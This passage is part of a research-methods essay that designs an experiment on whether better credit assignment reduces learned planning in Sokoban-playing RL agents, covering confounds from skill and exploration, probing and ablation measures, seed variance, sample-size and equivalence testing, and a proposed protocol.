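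| Brinkmann and colleagues | Nothing in training | The procedure for finding a path | Delayed rewards and a choice between candidate plans |
| Hamrick and colleagues | Use of built-in search in training and at test time | Scores on eight tasks | Search at test time for the One-Step agent; probes of the policy network |
| Chelu and colleagues | Direction of built-in planning, shape of the environment | Accuracy of values, speed of learning | A planner that the network learned by itself |

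## Running the comparison and interpreting the result

Even an experiment that filled these gaps would be hard to interpret. Agents with better credit assignment will probably also be better at Sokoban, and better agents may plan more for that reason alone.

### Skill and planning

Stronger credit assignment can reduce planning through substitution, by improving the agent's direct responses and leaving less for a planner to do. It can also increase planning by making the agent more skilful. An agent that often gets three boxes onto targets sees many positions near the end of a level, where one careless push can make the level unsolvable, so it gets more practice at looking ahead.

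Better planning in turn helps an agent solve more levels, because the agent blocks fewer of its own boxes. Luck affects both planning and the number of levels solved, since a fortunate set of initial weights might help an agent learn to plan, learn good direct responses, or both.

Random assignment keeps luck from biasing the comparison, because lucky agents are equally likely to end up in either group. The groups can still differ in skill because the treatment itself changes it, so the experimenter has to decide whether planning that comes from greater skill should count as part of the effect.

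If every agent trains for the same number of steps before the measurement, the comparison estimates Δ as defined at the start, which is the total effect of credit assignment on planning by every route, including its effect on how far the agents get in training. A rise in planning might therefore only mean that the weak-credit agents had not yet got as far.

Comparing agents with equal solve rates can give the wrong answer, however many agents there are. Suppose an agent's solve rate is the sum of what its direct responses achieve and what planning adds. Direct responses solve 60% of levels under weak credit assignment and 70% under strong. In both groups, planning adds 10, 20 or 30 percentage points, depending only on luck, so stronger credit assignment has no effect on it. Weak-credit agents then solve 70%, 80% or 90% of levels, and strong-credit agents solve 80%, 90% or 100%. Among agents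 that solve 90%, planning contributes 30 points in the weak-credit group and 20 in the strong-credit group, which would wrongly suggest that strong credit assignment reduced planning by a third.

The error comes from selecting agents by something that both the treatment and planning affect. Unlike a strong-credit agent, a weak-credit agent needs an unusually good planner to reach 90%. Dropping agents that never learn the puzzle has a similar effect, because the remaining weak-credit agents are the luckier ones. The main analysis should therefore include every agent.

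Another problem with stopping each agent when it first reaches 90% is that the strong-credit agents would have trained for less time. In the training that Bush and colleagues used, the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0004 to zero. It would be about 0.0003 for an agent stopped after 60 million steps and about 0.00016 for one stopped after 150 million. The two agents could therefore differ because one network's weights had settled more than the other's.

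A better version matches whole groups. The experimenter uses a pilot study to find how much longer weak-credit agents must train to reach the same average solve rate as strong-credit agents. The entire weak-credit group then trains for that long, so no agent's luck affects when it is measured. But this estimates the effect of replacing extra experience with better credit assignment, which is a different effect from Δ.

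The experimenter can also plot planning against solve rate throughout training. If both groups follow the same curve and the strong-credit agents are further along it, their greater skill is enough to explain why they plan more. A lower curve for the strong-credit group is good evidence for substitution only if that group also plans less at equal training steps. In the example above, its curve is 10 points lower at every solve rate, although both groups plan the same amount on average.

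The main comparison should therefore be between groups trained for the same number of steps, with the curves as supporting evidence. Training all groups until they solve nearly every level would also help, because it reduces the difference in skill without selecting agents.

Skill can also inflate E, the measure based on erasing stored plans. Suppose erasing the path channels reduces one agent's solve rate from 60% to 30% and another's from 80% to 40%, while erasing other channels has no effect. E is 30 points for the first agent and 40 for the second, even though both lose half their successes. The experimenter should therefore also report E as a share of each agent's normal solve rate.

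### Exploration, tuning and hidden plans

Agents can differ in how randomly they act as well as in skill. During training, Bush and colleagues' agent sampled its actions from its policy, with a small bonus for staying random. After training, it always took the most probable action. Testing all agents with their most probable actions stops randomness from lowering their scores directly. It doesn't undo the effects of randomness on training, where an agent that acts more randomly sees more unusual positions and may have more reason to plan.

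A pilot study can estimate how much differences in exploration affect E. The experimenter trains some weak-credit agents with half the usual bonus and some with double, then records the changes in E and in the policy's entropy, a standard measure of its randomness. Suppose doubling the bonus raises entropy by 0.2 and E by 1 point. If the strong-credit agents' entropy is 0.1 lower than the weak-credit agents', the difference in exploration accounts for only about half a point of any fall in E.

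Training settings can also favour one group. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, changing one setting, the limit on how far the policy can move in one update, raised the rewards of three algorithms on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. They then overtook a fourth algorithm that had been ahead. Bush and colleagues' settings come from ordinary training, so they may suit weak credit assignment better. The main comparison should still use the same settings for both groups so that only credit assignment differs. A smaller second comparison could tune the learning rate separately for each group, choosing it by solve rate and never by how much the agents plan.

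The strong-credit agents might also plan in a form that the probes miss. Bush and colleagues' probes can detect a plan only if a weighted sum can read it from a layer's memory at the matching square. But a DRC agent also carries information between steps in each layer's output. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the memory with its average value at the start of each step, performance fell by about 21%, but when they did the same to the output, the agent solved no levels. If strong credit assignment moved more of the plan from memory to output, scores from memory probes would fall without any change in planning.

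The experimenter should therefore train probes on both groups of agents and use pilot agents from both to choose the probing targets. Choosing targets using only weak-credit agents would bias the test towards the kind of plan those agents form. Bush and colleagues also suggest nonlinear probes for agents whose concepts a linear probe cannot read. Nonlinear probes can do more of the computation themselves, so it is even more important to compare them with a baseline from an untrained network.

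Automatic labelling of path channels can cause a similar bias in E. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested their method on the network they had labelled by hand, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. If the method misses more path channels in one group, that group will seem to plan less. Labelling two or three agents per group by hand would show whether the errors are similar across groups.

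### Variation between agents

Two agents trained the same way can turn out very differently because the random seed determines the initial weights and affects which experiences the agent has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) demonstrated this with ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, changing only the seed between runs. When the researchers split the runs into two sets of five, the average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016.

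*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives another example from the same task, in which two tests indicated a real difference between algorithms that in fact performed equally well. With five seeds per algorithm, the p-value was 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference, calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

Comparing averages without any test is worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) of Atari 100k, a benchmark on which agents learn Atari games from little experience. With five runs per game, a change that only added random noise looked like an improvement in more than half of comparisons. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty.

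More recent results also show that a few seeds give an imprecise estimate of performance. *CRAX* reports 20 training runs of every baseline algorithm on eight tasks. With two seeds, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score. It narrowed to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, and further seeds helped little on most tasks. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because some agents never learned a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance.

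Published results give little idea of how much planning varies between agents. Bush and colleagues' error bars come from training their probes five times on the same agent, so they show how reliable the probes are, not how much agents differ. The best available clue comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who counted 38, 28, 36, 35 and 33 planning channels in five independently trained networks (mean 34, standard deviation 3.8). This is only a rough guide, because the number of channels is not the same as how much an agent relies on its plans.

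### How many agents to train

The number of agents depends on the size of the effect. Let d be the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation within a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

agents. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula slightly underestimates small samples, so one extra agent per group is sensible.

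The table shows the formula applied to four groups, all with the long reward delay: weak and strong credit assignment, each on fixed and new layouts.

| Difference d | Agents per group | Runs in four groups | Training steps at 250 million per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 64 billion |
| 0.75 | 29 | 116 | 29 billion |
| 1 | 16 | 64 | 16 billion |
| 1.5 | 8 | 32 | 8 billion |

With the 100-step wait, only about 66 million of the 250 million steps in each run would be puzzle moves. That should be enough to observe planning, since Bush and colleagues' agent developed most of its planning within 50 million steps.

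Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a fall of one fifth in planning. If planning varies between agents as much as Taufeeque and colleagues' channel counts do, relative to their average, d is about 1.8 and five agents per group are enough. But the standard deviation of those counts is imprecise because it comes from only five networks. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 10.9 channels. At the upper end, d is only 0.62, and each group needs about 42 agents. The experimenter therefore needs a pilot study that measures E itself before choosing the sample size.

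Testing each agent on more levels can't replace training more agents, because it doesn't reduce the variation between them. Suppose E has a standard deviation of 8 points between agents, and measuring it on 1,000 levels adds an error of about 2 points. The combined standard deviation is about 8.2 points. Using 4,000 levels halves the measurement error but only lowers the combined standard deviation to about 8.1 points.

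Adding the short-delay groups doubles the experiment to 128 runs, or 32 billion steps when d is 1. These groups make it possible to subtract side effects of the treatment, but the subtraction adds noise. With 16 agents per group, the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between Δ at the long and short delays is about 52%. Raising it to 80% would take about 32 agents per group.

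Pairing the agents might reduce the cost. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used the same 50 seeds for every version of its algorithm and averaged the differences between runs with the same seed. In the Sokoban experiment, each weak-credit agent could share its initial weights and order of levels with a strong-credit agent. If the correlation within pairs is ρ, the required number becomes

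$$n \approx \frac{16\,(1-\rho)}{d^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between paired agents would halve the number of agents needed. However, the two agents in a pair soon take different actions and see different positions, so the correlation might be close to zero. Pairing is still worth doing, but only a pilot study could justify training fewer agents.

The same paper averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints. The deep-learning agents' scores from the final checkpoint alone varied more between seeds. Averaging E over several late checkpoints would reduce this noise with little extra compute.

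Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test when the groups may have different variances, which is likely here. Bootstrap intervals are a useful addition because scores are often skewed, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The experimenter needs to resample whole agents, since results from the same agent at different checkpoints or levels are not independent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of runs. That is a good second analysis, but it could hide an important result if strong credit assignment stopped only a few agents from planning.

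Testing many measures would also produce false alarms. Five measures and four comparisons make 20 tests, and on average one will be significant at the 5% level even if the treatment does nothing. A better approach is to choose two main tests, E on fixed layouts and E on new layouts, both with the long delay. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, each test must be significant at the 2.5% level. This raises the number of agents needed per group at d = 1 from 16 to 19.

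### Showing that planning did not change

The independence hypothesis predicts no difference, but a non-significant result is not enough to support it. Colas and colleagues explain that such a result means only that there is too little evidence of a difference, perhaps because the sample is small.

An *equivalence test* can provide evidence that any difference in planning between the groups is too small to matter. Before training, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest change in planning considered too small to matter. The groups count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for Δ lies within the margin in either direction.

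A reasonable margin for E is 6 points, about a fifth of the 31 points calculated for Taufeeque and colleagues' agent. Suppose E also has a standard deviation of 6 points within each group, and each group has 16 agents. The table shows three possible results.

| Measured Δ | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6.3 to 2.3 | −5.6 to 1.6 | Equivalent |
| −3.5 | −7.8 to 0.8 | −7.1 to 0.1 | Inconclusive |
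| −6 | −10.3 to −1.7 | −9.6 to −2.4 | Planning fell |

Neither −2 nor −3.5 is significantly different from zero, but only −2 supports independence. A result of −3.5 would be a reason to train more agents, but only if the experimenter had planned for this in advance, because adding agents until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

A narrower equivalence margin requires more agents per group. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about 17 per group when the margin is one standard deviation and about 69 when it is half a standard deviation.

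### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. It uses Sokoban, delays only the completion bonus and combines the precautions described so far.

1. **Fix the predictions and measures.** Write down what each of the three predictions implies for Δ, then fix the two main tests, the equivalence margin and the rules for handling failed runs. A pilot study with a few agents per group comes first, to set the length of the wait, the probing targets and the sample size. The pilot agents do not count towards the final result.
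2. **Train the agents.** Use the same network, number of steps and settings in every group, and pair the seeds. Run the groups side by side on the same machines so that a software update cannot affect only one of them. Save a copy of each agent every million steps for the first 50 million and every ten million after that.
3. **Run the manipulation check.** Do this before measuring any planning. The pilot study should set a minimum improvement, such as halving the error in the estimated advantages of decisions whose effects come more than 20 steps later. If the treatment falls short, the experiment has not tested the conjecture, whatever happens to planning.
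4. **Probe for plans.** Train new probes for each agent and simulate the decoded routes. Whoever chooses the layers and settings should not know which treatment an agent received.
5. **Intervene.** Confirm on levels with a long and a short route that the agents use the decoded plans, then measure E by erasing the path channels.
6. **Test on unseen levels.** Compare solve rates and E on training levels and new ones, then run the corridor test with its decoys.

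The last step is especially useful for agents trained on fixed layouts. If strong credit assignment leads them to store answers, the gap between their solve rates on training levels and new levels should widen. An agent might also have a low E on familiar levels and a high E on new ones, which would mean it had kept a planner but stopped relying on it where stored responses were good enough.

The protocol also needs a positive control, a comparison in which planning should clearly differ. The experimenter could train six more weak-credit agents on levels where every box can go straight to its own target and no push can block another box. Direct responses are enough for these levels, so the agents should plan little. In the corridor test, they should push the box onto the entrance target every time, however long they have to think. If the measures can't distinguish these agents from ordinary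 ones, a result of "no change" in the main experiment would be very weak evidence that planning stayed the same.

These agents will also be worse at ordinary Sokoban, so they can show only that the measures respond to a large difference. A second control tests smaller differences. The experimenter takes finished agents, reduces the values stored in their path channels by 25%, 50% or 75% at the start of every step, and measures E again. The solve rate with the path channels fully erased stays the same, while the solve rate with the other channels erased should fall as the plan gets weaker, so E should shrink. The smallest reduction that produces a detectable drop in E shows how sensitive the experiment is.

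### What each outcome would mean

The table covers the long-delay groups and assumes that the manipulation check and both positive controls succeeded.

| Outcome | Prediction it supports | Remaining alternative | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning falls on fixed and new layouts | Substitution, through a shortcut that works across layouts | A side effect of the treatment, such as less exploration, or plans in a form the measures miss | See whether planning also falls with the short delay; repeat with another treatment |
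| Planning falls only on fixed layouts | Substitution, through stored responses | Weak-credit agents are still learning, and their planning will fade later | Train both groups for longer; compare familiar and new levels |
| Planning stays within the margin on both | Independence | Substitution and complementarity cancel out, or ordinary credit assignment was already good enough | Vary the number of layouts; weaken credit assignment further |
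| Planning rises | Complementarity | Weak-credit agents have not learned the puzzle well enough to plan | Plot planning against solve rate; train the weak-credit group for longer |
| The measures disagree | None yet | Credit assignment changes how agents plan or use their plans, or one measure is faulty | Compare the pattern with the controls; examine a few agents by hand |

The most informative result for the original conjecture would be a fall in planning on fixed layouts and equivalence on new ones. This would mean that better credit assignment replaces planning only where an agent can store the answers. Developers could not then expect it to prevent planning in agents that constantly face new situations.

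If planning falls everywhere, the short-delay groups are needed to distinguish substitution from a side effect of the treatment. If E falls almost as much with the short delay as with the long one, most of the fall is unrelated to late rewards, and substitution has little support. If E hardly falls with the short delay, a side effect is a much less likely explanation. Repeating the result with both COCOA and 80-step returns would make a side effect even less likely, because the two treatments have different side effects.

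If the decoded routes still work but E falls, direct responses are probably overriding the plans, as seemed to happen in Leela's forgotten puzzles. That would support only a weaker form of substitution, since the planner would still be there. If probe scores fall but E and the corridor results do not, the plan has most likely moved to a part of the network that the probes do not read.
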